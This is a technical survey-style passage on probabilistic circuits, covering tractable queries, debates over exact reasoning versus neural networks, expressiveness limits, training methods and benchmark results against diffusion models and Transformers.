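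The table lists the main queries with properties that are sufficient for each, where p and q are circuits.

| Query | Sufficient properties | Cost at most proportional to | Hardness otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | smooth, decomposable | size of p | #P-hard in general |
| Most probable explanation | smooth, decomposable, deterministic | size of p | NP-hard without determinism |
| Marginal MAP over Q | smooth, decomposable, deterministic with respect to Q | size of p | NP-hard, even for naive Bayes |
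| Entropy of p | smooth, decomposable, deterministic | size of p | coNP-hard without determinism |
| Product of p and q; expectation of q under p | compatible | size of p × size of q | #P-hard to build the product |
| Cross-entropy, −Σ p log q | compatible, q deterministic | size of p × size of q | #P-hard without determinism |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | compatible, both deterministic | size of p × size of q | #P-hard without determinism |
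| Backdoor adjustment | structured-decomposable, deterministic with respect to X and Z together | (size of p)² | #P-hard, even if structured-decomposable and deterministic |

The hardness results apply to whole classes of circuits, so an individual circuit that lacks a property may still be tractable. Choi and colleagues give a small circuit for which marginal MAP can be computed exactly without marginal determinism, and Wang and colleagues note that some incompatible circuits can be efficiently rearranged into compatible ones. When a step in a pipeline is intractable, Vergari and colleagues suggest approximating only that step and keeping the others exact. The final answer is an approximation, but we know which operation introduced the error.

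## Three views of what circuits are good for

The results so far are mathematical, and they leave open whether anyone should build AI systems out of circuits. Advocates of exact reasoning argue that people should, and sceptics disagree. A third view is to keep neural networks for perception and language and add a circuit where exact answers matter. These views can overlap. Van den Broeck, for example, defends circuits as models in their own right and also uses them to steer language models.

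### The case for exact reasoning

Peharz begins with the point that an AI system needs to represent what it knows and draw conclusions from it. Probability theory draws conclusions with two rules. The sum rule averages over facts we don't know, and the product rule incorporates facts we have observed. Every probabilistic conclusion comes from applying these rules in some sequence. By Cox's theorem, under certain common-sense assumptions, probability is the only sound way to extend true-or-false logic to degrees of plausibility.

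The rules also reproduce familiar patterns of reasoning. In one of Peharz's examples, a PhD student's experiments give poor results, perhaps because the theory is wrong or because the code has a bug. The two causes are unrelated at first, but once the student has seen the poor results, finding a bug makes it less likely that the theory is wrong.

Another argument is that a system with inconsistent probabilities can make decisions that are certain to lose money. Suppose a system assigns probability 0.1 to a fault and 0.85 to no fault, and accepts bets at those prices. Someone can buy two tickets from it for 0.95 in total, one that pays 1 if there is a fault and one that pays 1 if there is not. One ticket always pays, so the system loses 0.05 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. To avoid one, a system has to take all its betting prices from a single probability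 distribution. Peharz treats this as only a sanity check, since a system can pass it and still have badly wrong probabilities.

### One model for many questions

A neural classifier learns a single conditional distribution and so avoids most of the work of probabilistic reasoning. Peharz points out that a network predicting a label from a set of features cannot predict some of those features from the others.

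Suppose we train a classifier to predict a fault in the plant from the alarm and the shutdown. Even if it learns perfectly, all it knows is these four numbers:

| Alarm (A) | Shutdown (S) | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.051 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.102 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.005 |

Now suppose the link to the alarm fails, and the engineer knows only that the plant has shut down. The correct answer is an average of 0.998 and 0.102, weighted by how often the alarm sounds during a shutdown and how often it doesn't:

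0.998 × 0.906 + 0.102 × 0.094 ≈ 0.914.

The classifier doesn't contain these weights, because it never learned how the alarm and the shutdown are related. The engineer could fill in the alarm's most common value, silence, but the classifier would then give a fault probability of 0.102. It also can't answer questions such as "How likely is a shutdown if the alarm sounds?" The plant circuit answers both questions from the same thirteen edges.

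Training a separate network for each question is impractical. Each variable may be observed, asked about or ignored, so n variables allow about 3ⁿ patterns of question, or about 7 × 10²³ for the commuter's fifty streets. Separately trained networks can also give contradictory answers, which again exposes the system to a Dutch book.

Many questions about whether a system is trustworthy can be posed as probabilistic inference. In a 2022 tutorial, Choi and colleagues use a marginal to find how likely a treatment is for a patient with missing records. They use the difference between two expected predictions to measure how much a prediction changes with a protected attribute such as sex or race. To assess whether small changes to an input could fool a classifier, they compute its average output when random noise is added to the input. Choi's *Probabilistic Reasoning and Learning for Trustworthy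 AI* presents tractable probabilistic reasoning as a common framework for such questions about fairness, robustness and interpretability.

### Which models give exact answers

Neural networks can also represent joint distributions, as those that generate text and images do, but most can answer only a few kinds of query exactly. The table draws mainly on Peharz's survey of these models and a 2020 tutorial by Choi and colleagues.

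| Model | How it defines a distribution | Probability of a complete assignment | Marginals and conditionals | Drawing a sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | predicts each variable from the ones before it | exact | exact only for some, depending on the order | exact |
| Variational autoencoder | turns a random code into data with a neural network | lower bound | approximate | exact |
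| Generative adversarial network | turns a random code into data and learns by trying to fool a second network | usually unavailable | no tractable method | exact |
| Normalizing flow | applies reversible transformations to a simple distribution | exact | approximate, except for trivial transformations | exact |
| Energy-based model | gives every assignment a score, which needs rescaling to become a probability | known only up to a constant | approximate | approximate |
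| Diffusion model | learns to turn noise into data in small steps | usually approximate | approximate | approximate |
| Bayesian network | multiplies entries from small tables | exact | exact, but exponential in the treewidth | exact |
| Gaussian process | treats the values of an unknown function as jointly Gaussian | exact | exact, but cubic in the number of data points | exact |
| Smooth, decomposable circuit | combines simple distributions through sums and products | exact, linear in circuit size | exact, linear in circuit size | exact |

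An autoregressive model of the plant might use the order F, A, S:

P(F, A, S) = P(F) × P(A | F) × P(S | F, A).

The probability of a fault with an alarm is then the product of the first two factors. But the probability of a shutdown is a sum over all four combinations of F and A. With fifty yes-or-no variables, the same sum for the last variable has 2⁴⁹ terms. Reordering the variables would only make different marginals easy to compute. Language models such as GPT have the same limitation. They give an exact probability for the next token (a word or part of a word), but *Symbolic Reasoning in the Age of Large Language Models* (Van den Broeck, 2025) notes that looking twenty tokens ahead means considering more sentences than there are atoms in the universe.

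A variational autoencoder is a mixture with infinitely many components, one for each value of its random code. In general, nobody can compute the exact probability it gives to a data point, so developers train it on a lower bound instead. A lower bound may be good enough for training, but it is much less useful for conditional probabilities, which are ratios. In the plant example, P(F=1, S=1) is at least 0.09 and P(S=1) is at least 0.06, but dividing the first bound by the second gives 1.5, which is too large to be a probability.

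Peharz remarks that the approximations used with diffusion models can be difficult to validate in practice. This is partly because the exact answer, the obvious thing to compare an approximation with, is usually unavailable. In a 2020 manuscript, Choi and colleagues describe the irony that as models get closer to the true distribution, they get further from the goal of solving problems by reasoning with that distribution.

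Errors can also build up when one approximate answer feeds into the next, which the 2020 tutorial compares to flying blindfolded. Peharz gives an example of the information lost when a program passes on a single value instead of a distribution. A quantity has a 99.9% chance of coming from a bell curve centred on −10, and a 0.1% chance of lying in an extremely narrow range around 9. The density is highest at 9, so a program that keeps only the most probable value will pass on 9, although the average is −9.981. If the quantity is a patient's blood flow and the next step is a diagnosis, the result could be badly wrong. Peharz therefore recommends keeping the whole distribution until the final decision.

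Vergari also argues, in an abstract for the University of Edinburgh's *ANC Workshop* (2025), that even approximate inference consists of tractable computations, so understanding tractability helps researchers design better approximations. Vergari does not require exactness in every case. A research statement on the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' page *Dr. Antonio Vergari* sets the goal of certifying that a model either delivers exactly what we expect or provides bounds on its computations.

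### What the advocates concede

Peharz concedes that circuits offer no free lunch, since some distributions need enormous circuits. In practice, researchers look for the circuit that best approximates the data while keeping inference tractable. The approximation is then in the model instead of the calculation.

Peharz also lists three requirements for making the best possible decision: a loss function that reflects what we care about, the true distribution, and an exact calculation of the expected loss. Circuits help directly only with the calculation. Peharz adds that the conclusions are worthless if the model differs too much from reality.

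Other researchers are blunter about the loss of expressive power. Zuidberg Dos Martires (2024), in *Probabilistic Neural Circuits*, calls it a "hefty price." In the review *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models*, Sidheekh and Natarajan judge that circuits are still far less expressive than deep generative models. Advocates answer that the gap has been closing. Van den Broeck (2024), in *Tractable Probabilistic Circuits*, raises the objection "Cute, but these models cannot compete?" and replies with image benchmarks on which circuits have steadily improved. Peharz suspects that many researchers neglect tractable models because they assume these models must perform worse.

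Some advocates claim circuits are also easier to understand. *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* (2026) describes circuits in which the choice among a sum node's inputs depends on where a data point lies in the input space. Its impact statement calls the guarantees of exact inference essential in applications such as medical diagnosis and safety-critical decisions. It also says the design improves interpretability, because each choice corresponds to an identifiable region of that space.

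### The sceptical case

Sceptics of probabilistic circuits can start from the record of neural networks over the last decade or so. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) notes that neural networks power today's most capable AI systems, though they remain hard to understand. (The "circuits" in that title are small groups of connections inside a neural network, not probabilistic circuits.) A neural network can learn almost any internal computation that fits its data, whereas the designer of a probabilistic circuit rules out most of those computations before training, without knowing which ones the task needs.

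*Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology*, an online essay about making AI systems interpretable, presents this as a dilemma. Developers who impose a helpful structure on a neural network only lightly end up with a network about as messy as before, while those who impose it strictly "strangle" its flexibility. The essay's example is sparsity, which means removing most of a network's connections, and it estimates that useful levels of sparsity make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. It allows that careful tuning might find a workable compromise. The argument extends to probabilistic circuits, which the essay doesn't discuss, because a circuit that is only approximately decomposable loses its guarantee of exact marginals.

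A sceptic can also question whether exactness is worth much if the model is worse. Suppose a very simple circuit treats the alarm and the shutdown as independent. Its exact answer for the probability that both occur is 0.012, but the true probability is 0.094. Suppose also that a neural model has learned the dependence correctly but can only generate samples. An estimate from a thousand of its samples will typically be within about 0.01 of the true probability, which is much more accurate than the circuit's exact answer.

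This example favours the sceptic, since a small circuit can represent the plant perfectly and the event is fairly common. Sampling does much worse on rare events, including the kind of failure a safety engineer most wants to know about. The probability that there is a fault and the alarm sounds but the plant fails to shut down is 0.00095, so a thousand samples would include no such case nearly four times in ten.

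The other half of the sceptical case is that probabilistic models are no easier to understand than neural networks. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, another online essay, takes a textbook causal model in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, and either can make the pavement wet. The essay argues that this model looks easy to interpret mostly because of its labels. The mathematics is the same if we replace "sprinkler" with a random string, or use the same graph to model how exercise and room temperature affect sleep. On this account, interpreting a model means working out what its parts correspond to in the world, which is just as hard for an unlabelled node in a probabilistic model as for a neuron.

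The plant circuit is readable because a person chose and named its nodes. When a program learns a large circuit from data, the nodes have no such names. One circuit that Van den Broeck's group trained to model language has 32,768 hidden states and two billion parameters. Van den Broeck jokes about this objection in the 2025 talk, imagining a listener who complains of getting "another lousy feedforward neural network" after being promised reasoning algorithms.

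The doubt is older than this debate. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) observes that many papers declare their models interpretable without explaining why. It also questions the common claim that linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, are interpretable and deep neural networks are not.

### A division of labour

People who hold the third view accept much of what the sceptics say about capability. In the 2025 talk, Van den Broeck says that traditional symbolic algorithms are correct on every problem they can handle, but that their scope is limited and they are often intractable. He says that language models have unlimited scope and run efficiently, but that they are correct on many problems rather than all of them. A combined system could use each for what it does well.

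Van den Broeck's main example is a language model whose text must satisfy a constraint, such as containing a certain phrase. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each next token should be multiplied by the probability that the finished text will satisfy the constraint if that token comes next. The first probability is easy to get from the language model, but the second is a sum over all possible continuations. Van den Broeck therefore trains a circuit to imitate the language model, calls it a "digital twin", and uses it to compute the second probability. The result is exact for the circuit but approximate for the language model, and Van den Broeck describes the method as "abusing" Bayes' rule.

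Researchers have also combined circuits and neural networks in other ways. Sidheekh and Natarajan describe circuits whose sum weights come from a neural network that reads an input, such as an image. For any given input, the weights are fixed numbers, so inference about the output variables is still exact. In other work, researchers train a circuit with the help of a neural network that represents the data well, using that representation to guide what the circuit's latent variables stand for. After training, queries need only the circuit.

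Some combinations lose properties that made the circuit useful. For example, a normalizing flow placed at an arbitrary point in a circuit can mix variables that must stay separate at a product node, which breaks decomposability. Sidheekh and Natarajan report a condition that prevents this, but under it the flows can do no more than they could at the circuit's input nodes.

Zuidberg Dos Martires makes a different compromise with probabilistic neural circuits, where a neural network computes a sum node's weights from variables that come earlier in a chosen order. This adds expressive power, but exact marginals are guaranteed only when the variables we sum out come after the ones we keep. If the order for the plant were F, A, S, we could sum out the shutdown to find the probability of a fault with an alarm, but a larger model of this kind would have no general fast method for summing out the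 early variables.

Sidheekh and Natarajan aim to use the right level of structure for the task. A developer who needs only a few kinds of exact answer may be able to keep much of a neural network's flexibility.

### Where the views part

The first disagreement is about modelling power. Everyone agrees that exact inference restricts what a circuit of a given size can represent. Advocates expect better designs and larger circuits to make this restriction acceptable, while sceptics expect it to remain too severe on the hardest tasks. In a combined system, the circuit can be a weaker model than the neural network, but it must still be accurate enough to be useful.

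A circuit's weights have a clear probabilistic meaning, and its structure shows how it breaks a distribution into parts. People disagree about whether this helps anyone understand what a large circuit has learned.

The views also differ on specification and proof. A specification is a formal statement of what a system must or must not do. "The plant shuts down whenever there is a fault" is easy to check against the plant circuit, where a violation has probability 0.00495. It is much harder to write "the system never gives harmful advice" as a condition on a circuit's variables, and a proof covers only the condition as written.

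Finally, a guarantee about a model may not hold in the world. The figure of 0.00495 is exact for the circuit, but it could be far too low for the real plant if the probabilities have changed since someone measured them, or if the shutdown valve can fail in a way that none of the three variables describes.

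## What tractability costs in modelling power

A circuit can represent any distribution over a finite set of assignments if it is large enough. In the worst case, it needs one product node for each assignment and a sum node that weights them all, which makes it equivalent to the joint table. The drawback of tractability is therefore the size a circuit may need to be. The term "expressive efficiency" refers to how large a model of a given class must be to represent a given distribution.

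Under standard assumptions, distributions whose marginals are hard to compute have no small smooth and decomposable circuit. This limitation is mild, because no other model could compute those marginals quickly either. A more serious limitation is that a distribution can have marginals that are easy to compute and still need an enormous circuit of this kind. Martens and Medabalimi found such a distribution in *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks* (2014), although Poon and Domingos had speculated in 2011 that none existed.

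### The spanning-tree distribution

A spanning tree is a set of edges that connects all the vertices of a graph without forming a cycle. With m vertices and one yes-or-no variable for each possible edge, there are n = m(m − 1)/2 variables. The distribution gives every spanning tree the same probability and every other set of edges probability zero. There are m^(m−2) spanning trees, which is too many to list when m is large.

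The marginals are nevertheless easy, because of a theorem by Kirchhoff that turns counting spanning trees into computing a determinant. We write a matrix with each vertex's number of edges on the diagonal and −1 wherever two vertices share an edge. We then delete one row and the matching column and take the determinant. For four vertices with all six edges available, this gives

det [3, −1, −1; −1, 3, −1; −1, −1, 3] = 16.

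To find out how many of these trees lack a particular edge, we remove that edge from the graph and count again:

det [2, −1, −1; −1, 3, −1; −1, −1, 3] = 8.

Half the trees lack the edge, so it is present with probability 1/2. If we know an edge is present, we merge the two vertices it connects. Martens and Medabalimi show that this method can compute any marginal in time proportional to n^1.19.

They also prove that a smooth, decomposable and monotone circuit for this distribution needs more than 2^(m/30240) nodes once m is above 20. (A monotone circuit has no negative weights or inputs, like all the circuits described above.)

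The proof begins by writing the output of a circuit with s nodes as a sum of at most s² terms of the form g(y) × h(z). The functions g and h are non-negative. The sets y and z have no variables in common, and each contains between a third and two thirds of all the variables. Each term therefore splits the edges into two large groups and applies a separate function to each.

Because nothing in the sum is negative, terms can't cancel, so each term must be zero for every set of edges that is not a spanning tree. We colour an edge red if g depends on it and blue if h does. Suppose a triangle has red edges a and b and a blue edge c, and a term is positive for one tree that contains a and b and for another that contains c. Then g is positive for the first tree's red edges and h is positive for the second tree's blue edges, so the term is also positive for those edges combined. But the combined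 edges include the whole triangle, and a spanning tree can't contain a cycle, which is a contradiction. The term must therefore be zero either for all trees that contain both a and b or for all trees that contain c.

Every triangle with edges of both colours imposes a restriction of this kind, and there are at least m³/60 such triangles. Martens and Medabalimi show that a random spanning tree satisfies all the restrictions with probability at most 2^(−m/15120). Each term therefore covers at most that fraction of the trees, so the sum needs at least 2^(m/15120) terms to cover them all. Since there are at most s² terms, s must be at least 2^(m/30240).

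This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. It also holds for circuits that only come arbitrarily close to the distribution. But the constant is so large that the bound is below 2 until the graph has 30,240 vertices, which corresponds to about 457 million variables. Martens and Medabalimi expect that a tighter analysis would improve it substantially. They leave open whether the distributions people want to model resemble this one.

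Deep Boltzmann machines, an older kind of neural generative model, can imitate any smooth and decomposable circuit with at most polynomial growth in size, while the reverse does not hold. These machines can represent the spanning-tree distribution at a size proportional to n, but they cannot compute marginals efficiently.

### What negative weights recover

A determinant uses subtraction, which a monotone circuit cannot do. Take three vertices and write u, v and w for the edges 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3. A version of Kirchhoff's theorem with a symbol for each edge gives

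(u + v)(u + w) − u² = uv + uw + vw.

Each term on the right represents one of the three spanning trees. Multiplying out the brackets also produces u², which corresponds to no tree, and the subtraction removes it. A monotone circuit cannot subtract, so any unwanted term it produces stays in the total.

Allowing even one subtraction can make a circuit exponentially smaller. *Negations are powerful even in small depth* (2025) gives a polynomial that can be computed as the difference of two small monotone circuits of depth three, but any single monotone circuit for it has size exponential in the number of variables. The theorem is about arithmetic circuits in general, so it does not by itself show that negative weights would help a probabilistic model as much.

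The pass that computes marginals still works with negative weights, because it only reorders and factors sums. However, *On the Relationship Between Probabilistic Circuits and Determinantal Point Processes* (2020) notes that a circuit with negative weights may not represent a probability distribution. For example, suppose we multiply a fair coin's distribution by 3 and subtract 2 times the distribution of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. The weights add up to 1, but the value for heads is 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.3.

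*Probabilistic Generating Circuits* (2021) introduced a class of models that represent a distribution as a generating polynomial. For the three-vertex graph, this is (uv + uw + vw)/3, where the coefficient of each term is the probability that exactly the edges in that term are present. Setting a symbol to 1 sums out its variable, and setting it to 0 keeps only the cases in which the edge is absent. Setting u = 0 and v = w = 1 gives 1/3, the probability that edge 1–2 is absent. The class includes ordinary circuits and determinantal point processes, which define the probability of a set through a determinant.

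*Probabilistic Generating Circuits—Demystified* (Agarwal, 2024) shows that generating circuits get their extra power from negative weights rather than from the polynomial. Any generating circuit can be converted into an ordinary circuit with negative weights, with only polynomial growth in size. Agarwal also proved that generating circuits lose tractable marginals when variables can take larger numbers of values, unless P equals NP, but that a suitable class of circuits with negative weights keeps them.

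A program that learns from data still needs some guarantee that the probabilities will not become negative. Loconte and colleagues proposed squaring the circuit's output. If f is a circuit with any real weights, then

p(x) = f(x)² / Σ_x f(x)²

is always a valid distribution. To compute the denominator we multiply the circuit by itself, which is tractable if the circuit is structured-decomposable and at most squares its size. They proved that for some distributions, squared circuits can be exponentially smaller than structured-decomposable monotone circuits.

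*On the Relationship Between Monotone and Squared Probabilistic Circuits* (Wang and Van den Broeck, 2024) proves that squared circuits are not better than monotone ones in general, even though they allow more weights. In its counterexample, the variables are the digits of a binary number, and the probability of each assignment is proportional to that number plus one. A monotone circuit for this distribution is tiny, because it only has to add the contributions of the digits.

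A squared circuit has to compute the square root instead. Suppose we arrange the sixteen values of four binary digits in a table, with the first two digits as rows and the last two as columns. Each entry is a number that depends on the row plus a number that depends on the column, so the table is a sum of two products, however many digits there are. The square roots √1, √2, √3 and so on don't follow this pattern. Wang and Van den Broeck use the square roots of prime numbers to show that the number of products needed grows exponentially with the number of digits, whichever signs we choose for the roots. Loconte, Mengel and Vergari independently proved the same separation and proposed circuits that add up several squares.

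For a sum node with two inputs, a and b, squaring the inputs and then adding them gives a² + b², which is a monotone circuit. Combining them first and then squaring can give (a − b)² = a² − 2ab + b², where the middle term subtracts probability. Wang and Van den Broeck's "Inception" circuits combine the two approaches by summing some latent variables inside the square and others outside it. They include monotone and squared structured-decomposable circuits as special cases and can be exponentially smaller than either. In their experiments, Inception circuits also modelled downsampled versions of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, better than monotone and squared circuits given the same computation time. However, exact inference can still take time proportional to the square of the circuit's size, and the largest circuits trained so far are monotone.

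### How circuits learn from data

Most large circuits learn their weights by expectation-maximization (EM). EM starts with a set of weights, computes the probability that each data point came from each input of a sum node, and then resets the weights to match those probabilities.

Suppose a ten-day log of the plant records alarms and shutdowns but not faults. Both occurred on two days, and neither occurred on the other eight. With the plant circuit's current weights, the probability of a fault is 0.998 on each of the two days and about 0.005 on each of the eight. The expected number of days with a fault is therefore about 2 × 0.998 + 8 × 0.005 = 2.04, so EM changes the weight of "fault" from 0.1 to about 0.2. It updates the other weights in the same way and then repeats the process. One upward and one downward pass per data point give all the required probabilities.

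For large datasets, programs update the weights after each batch of data. Gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks, also works. *SymCircuit* (Ju, 2026) trains the weights of sum nodes with an EM method called Anemone and the input distributions with a gradient method. When Ju also used EM for the inputs, the average log-likelihood fell from −5.37 to −25.30 early in training.

The starting weights also matter. Shao and Liu (2026) prove in *Latent State Utilization in Probabilistic Circuits* that if all the inputs of a sum node start out identical, with equal weights, neither EM nor the standard gradient methods can make them different. Every input receives the same share of every data point and so changes in the same way. In practice, random starting weights or rounding errors break the symmetry.

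A program also has to choose the circuit's structure. LearnSPN, an algorithm from 2013, builds it from the top down. It uses statistical tests to find groups of variables that are independent of each other and joins them with a product node. If it finds none, it divides the data into clusters and joins these with a sum node. It then repeats the process within each part and never goes back to correct an early mistake.

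The largest circuits use a fixed template instead. A hidden Markov model, for example, gives each position in a text a latent variable with h states. Each state depends on the previous one, and each character depends on the state at its position. For images, researchers often use a hidden Chow-Liu tree. They measure how strongly the variables in each pair depend on each other, connect the variables in the tree that captures the most dependence, and put a latent variable with h states at each node. The number h, called the hidden size, then determines how large the circuit is.

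### Routes to larger circuits

Early programs evaluated circuits node by node, which is slow on graphics processors. Newer ones group nodes with the same scope into blocks, so that evaluating a layer of sum nodes becomes a matrix multiplication. Peharz and colleagues introduced such a design in 2020, and Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck released PyJuice, a library for training large circuits, in 2024.

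Another approach, latent variable distillation, gets help from a neural network. Shao and Liu describe a version for images. They train a neural network on the images, sort its internal features into h clusters, and use each cluster as the initial value of a latent variable. Simple counts then give the circuit's starting weights, and EM continues from there. The finished circuit no longer needs the neural network. In its original form, distillation reached 4.39 bits per dimension on ImageNet32, in which each photograph is 32 pixels square, and a later version reached 4.06. (The measure is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each colour value of a pixel, so lower is better. These two scores use a colour encoding that loses some information, so they can't be compared with the lossless scores below.)

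Matrix multiplication also limits the size of a layer, because a layer with h inputs and h outputs has h² weights. *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the full matrix with two sparse steps. With the h states arranged in a square grid, the first step mixes the states within each column, and the second mixes the results within each row. Every input can still influence every output, but the layer needs only about 2h^1.5 operations. With 262,144 states, this reduces the operations per character from about 69 billion to 268 million, and training memory from 288 to 65 gigabytes.

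Multiplying two smaller circuits produces the same structure, so Zhang and colleagues chose starting weights by training several small circuits and multiplying them together. They then continued training from the result. In a test with 32,768 states, using these starting weights instead of random ones improved the score on a text benchmark from 1.88 to 1.81 bits per character.

### Results on text and images

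Zhang and colleagues tested the new circuits on four benchmarks. Text8 is Wikipedia text reduced to the 26 letters and spaces. LM1B, the One Billion Word dataset, uses a vocabulary of 8,192 word pieces. ImageNet64 is like ImageNet32 but with images 64 pixels square.

| Dataset | Measure (lower is better) | Earlier circuit | Monarch circuit | Neural models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text8 | bits per character | 1.69 | 1.57 | D3PM ≤ 1.61, SEDD ≤ 1.47 |
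| LM1B | perplexity | 320.78 | 190.34 | D3PM ≤ 137.9, SEDD ≤ 40.24 |
| ImageNet32, lossless | bits per dimension | 5.08 | 4.62 | RealNVP 4.28, Glow 4.09, VDM 3.72 |
| ImageNet64, lossless | bits per dimension | 5.05 | 4.33 | RealNVP 3.98, Glow 3.81, VDM 3.40 |

D3PM (2021) and SEDD (2024) are diffusion models for text, and VDM (2021) is a diffusion model for images. RealNVP (2017) and Glow (2018) are normalizing flows. The scores marked "≤" are upper bounds, so those models' true scores may be better.

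The Text8 circuit has 524,288 hidden states and needs about 805 million operations per character. Its score lies between those of the two diffusion models, and it generates 256 characters in 0.017 seconds, while D3PM takes 3.6 seconds. This is the best result for circuits in the table, but predicting letters is fairly easy because much of a letter's probability depends on the few letters before it.

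The gap is much wider on LM1B. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely word pieces the model is choosing among. The circuit's perplexity is nearly five times SEDD's, which means it needs at least 2.2 more bits per word piece. Zhang and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, since nobody had previously shown a circuit modelling language at this scale.

The image circuits have 16,384 hidden states and need about 6.3 million operations per pixel. On ImageNet32, they trail VDM by 0.90 bits per dimension, or about 2,800 bits per image. Part of this gap might come from a shortcut in the experiment. Zhang and colleagues divide each image into 8 × 8 pixel patches and score each patch separately, so the circuit can't learn how neighbouring patches are related.

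Larger patches don't seem to have helped much so far. An earlier workshop paper by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *Scaling Up Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, used patches four times as large with the same number of hidden states. Its circuit scored 4.04 on ImageNet32 with the lossy colour encoding, compared with 4.01 for the smaller patches, though the training also differed.

The best circuits are therefore clearly behind research models from 2021 to 2024, at least on images and on text with a realistic vocabulary. They are much further behind today's language and image models, which are far larger and were trained on far more data. None of these experiments tested a circuit on the tasks developers now use to judge language models, such as answering questions or writing software.

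### Diminishing returns

Larger circuits fit the data better, but each increase in size helps less than the last. Shao and Liu trained hidden Chow-Liu trees of different sizes on 16 × 16 patches from ImageNet32. The table gives the results for their baseline. A higher log-likelihood is better.

| Hidden states | Log-likelihood per patch | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | −2753.29 | |
| 32 | −2656.26 | 97.03 |
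| 64 | −2589.63 | 66.63 |
| 128 | −2542.23 | 47.40 |
| 256 | −2506.22 | 36.01 |
| 512 | −2480.20 | 26.02 |
| 1024 | −2467.50 | 12.70 |

Each doubling roughly quadruples the number of weights in these circuits, because they use full matrices.

Monarch matrices reduce the computation needed to double the number of hidden states, but the gains still shrink as the circuit grows. At 268 million operations per character, a hidden Markov model with full matrices reaches 1.726 bits per character on Text8, and a Monarch circuit reaches 1.609. The first doubling of the Monarch circuit, from 4,096 to 8,192 states, improved the score by 0.115 bits, but the last improved it by only 0.031. Even if every further doubling helped as much as the last, matching SEDD's score of 1.47 would take three or four more doublings, each nearly tripling the computation, for a total of roughly 40 times what the circuit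 needs now.

The limits proved for monotone circuits don't seem to explain this, because Shao and Liu found that their circuits don't use the capacity they already have. They divided the pixels of a patch into two groups in 563 ways and measured the mutual information between the groups. If a latent variable with h states connects two groups, their mutual information can be at most log₂ h bits, so each doubling of h allows one more bit. In the trained circuits, each doubling added only 0.23 bits on average. With 2,048 states, the circuits captured 3.62 of a possible 11 bits, although the real images contain at least 8.37 bits by a neural network's estimate.

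The circuit could therefore have represented much more of the structure in the images than it learned in training. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in their text circuits, where they could ignore up to 90% of the hidden states at each step without much loss.

Shao and Liu tried to improve training by choosing better starting points. A good circuit should assign each image clearly to a few states, and different images to different states. They measured both properties for several candidate circuits, before training or after two passes through the data, and continued with the most promising one. Choosing the tree and starting weights this way gained between 8.66 and 11.62 units of log-likelihood. For the largest circuits, this is almost as much as the gain from the last doubling in size. Random starting weights also did better than latent variable distillation at five of the seven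 sizes, so the neural teacher was less useful here than earlier work had suggested.

On whole images from ImageNet32, their method improved the score from 4.648 to 4.637 bits per dimension. This is close to the Monarch circuit's 4.62 and was reached with 512 hidden states rather than 16,384, but training it took many more passes through the data. Both scores are much worse than VDM's 3.72.

### Comparing circuits with Transformers

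In *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) identified two reasons why circuits trail Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. One is how circuits turn their internal state into a prediction, and the other is how they combine information from different parts of a text.

To predict the next word, a circuit such as a hidden Markov model takes a weighted average of fixed distributions, one for each hidden state. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so a word can get more than half the probability only if at least one state's distribution gives it more than half. Each distribution can do this for only one word. A circuit with 128 hidden states can therefore give more than half the probability to at most 128 different words across all contexts, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000. A Transformer gives each word a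 score, exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to 1, so it can give any word a high probability even with a small internal state.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by giving a hidden Markov model the Transformer's output method. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, the modified model did about as well as a small Transformer. On a larger sample of Wikipedia text, it improved greatly but remained behind the Transformer. However, the pass that computes marginals cannot handle the exponentiating and rescaling that this method requires. The explanation also applies mainly to small circuits. Zhao and colleagues used at most 128 hidden states, whereas the Monarch circuit for Text8 has 524,288 states for only 27 characters and still trails SEDD.

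Their other explanation is that a structured-decomposable circuit always groups positions in the same way, while a Transformer can connect different words in different sentences. Zhao and colleagues made artificial texts in which each symbol repeats either immediately or half a text later, and built two circuits, each with a grouping suited to one kind of text. On the kind that suited them, the circuits had prediction losses of 3.16 and 3.14, close to the Transformer's 3.02. On the other kind, their losses rose to about 6.3.

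This shows that a fixed grouping can be a severe restriction, but it may matter less on natural text. When Zhao and colleagues forced Transformers to use a fixed grouping too, the loss on Penn Treebank rose only from 3.818 to 3.827 or 3.871, depending on the grouping. Fixed grouping alone seems unlikely to explain a large gap on such text.

A circuit can mix several groupings as long as it remains decomposable. Zhao and colleagues show that this makes it more expressive in theory. A variable can switch between two functions that each have a small circuit, but whose groupings are so different that no single one suits both. On their artificial data, a mixture of separately trained circuits reduced the loss from 6.219 to 5.431, but on Penn Treebank the loss stayed at 6.527. Mixing groupings would also make some harder queries intractable, such as those that require multiplying the circuit by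 another one.

### New designs in 2026

In an ordinary circuit, the weights at a sum node are the same for all data. *Geometry-Aware Probabilistic Circuits via Voronoi Tessellations* gives each input of a sum node a centre and sends each data point to the input with the nearest centre. Each part of the circuit can then specialise in one region of the data, which may use the circuit's capacity better than adding more components everywhere.

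But the boundaries between regions are usually slanted. With centres at (0, 0) and (1, 1), a point in the unit square belongs to the first region if x + y is less than 1. We can't decide this from x alone or y alone, so we can't split an integral over the region into an integral over x times an integral over y, the step that exact marginals depend on.

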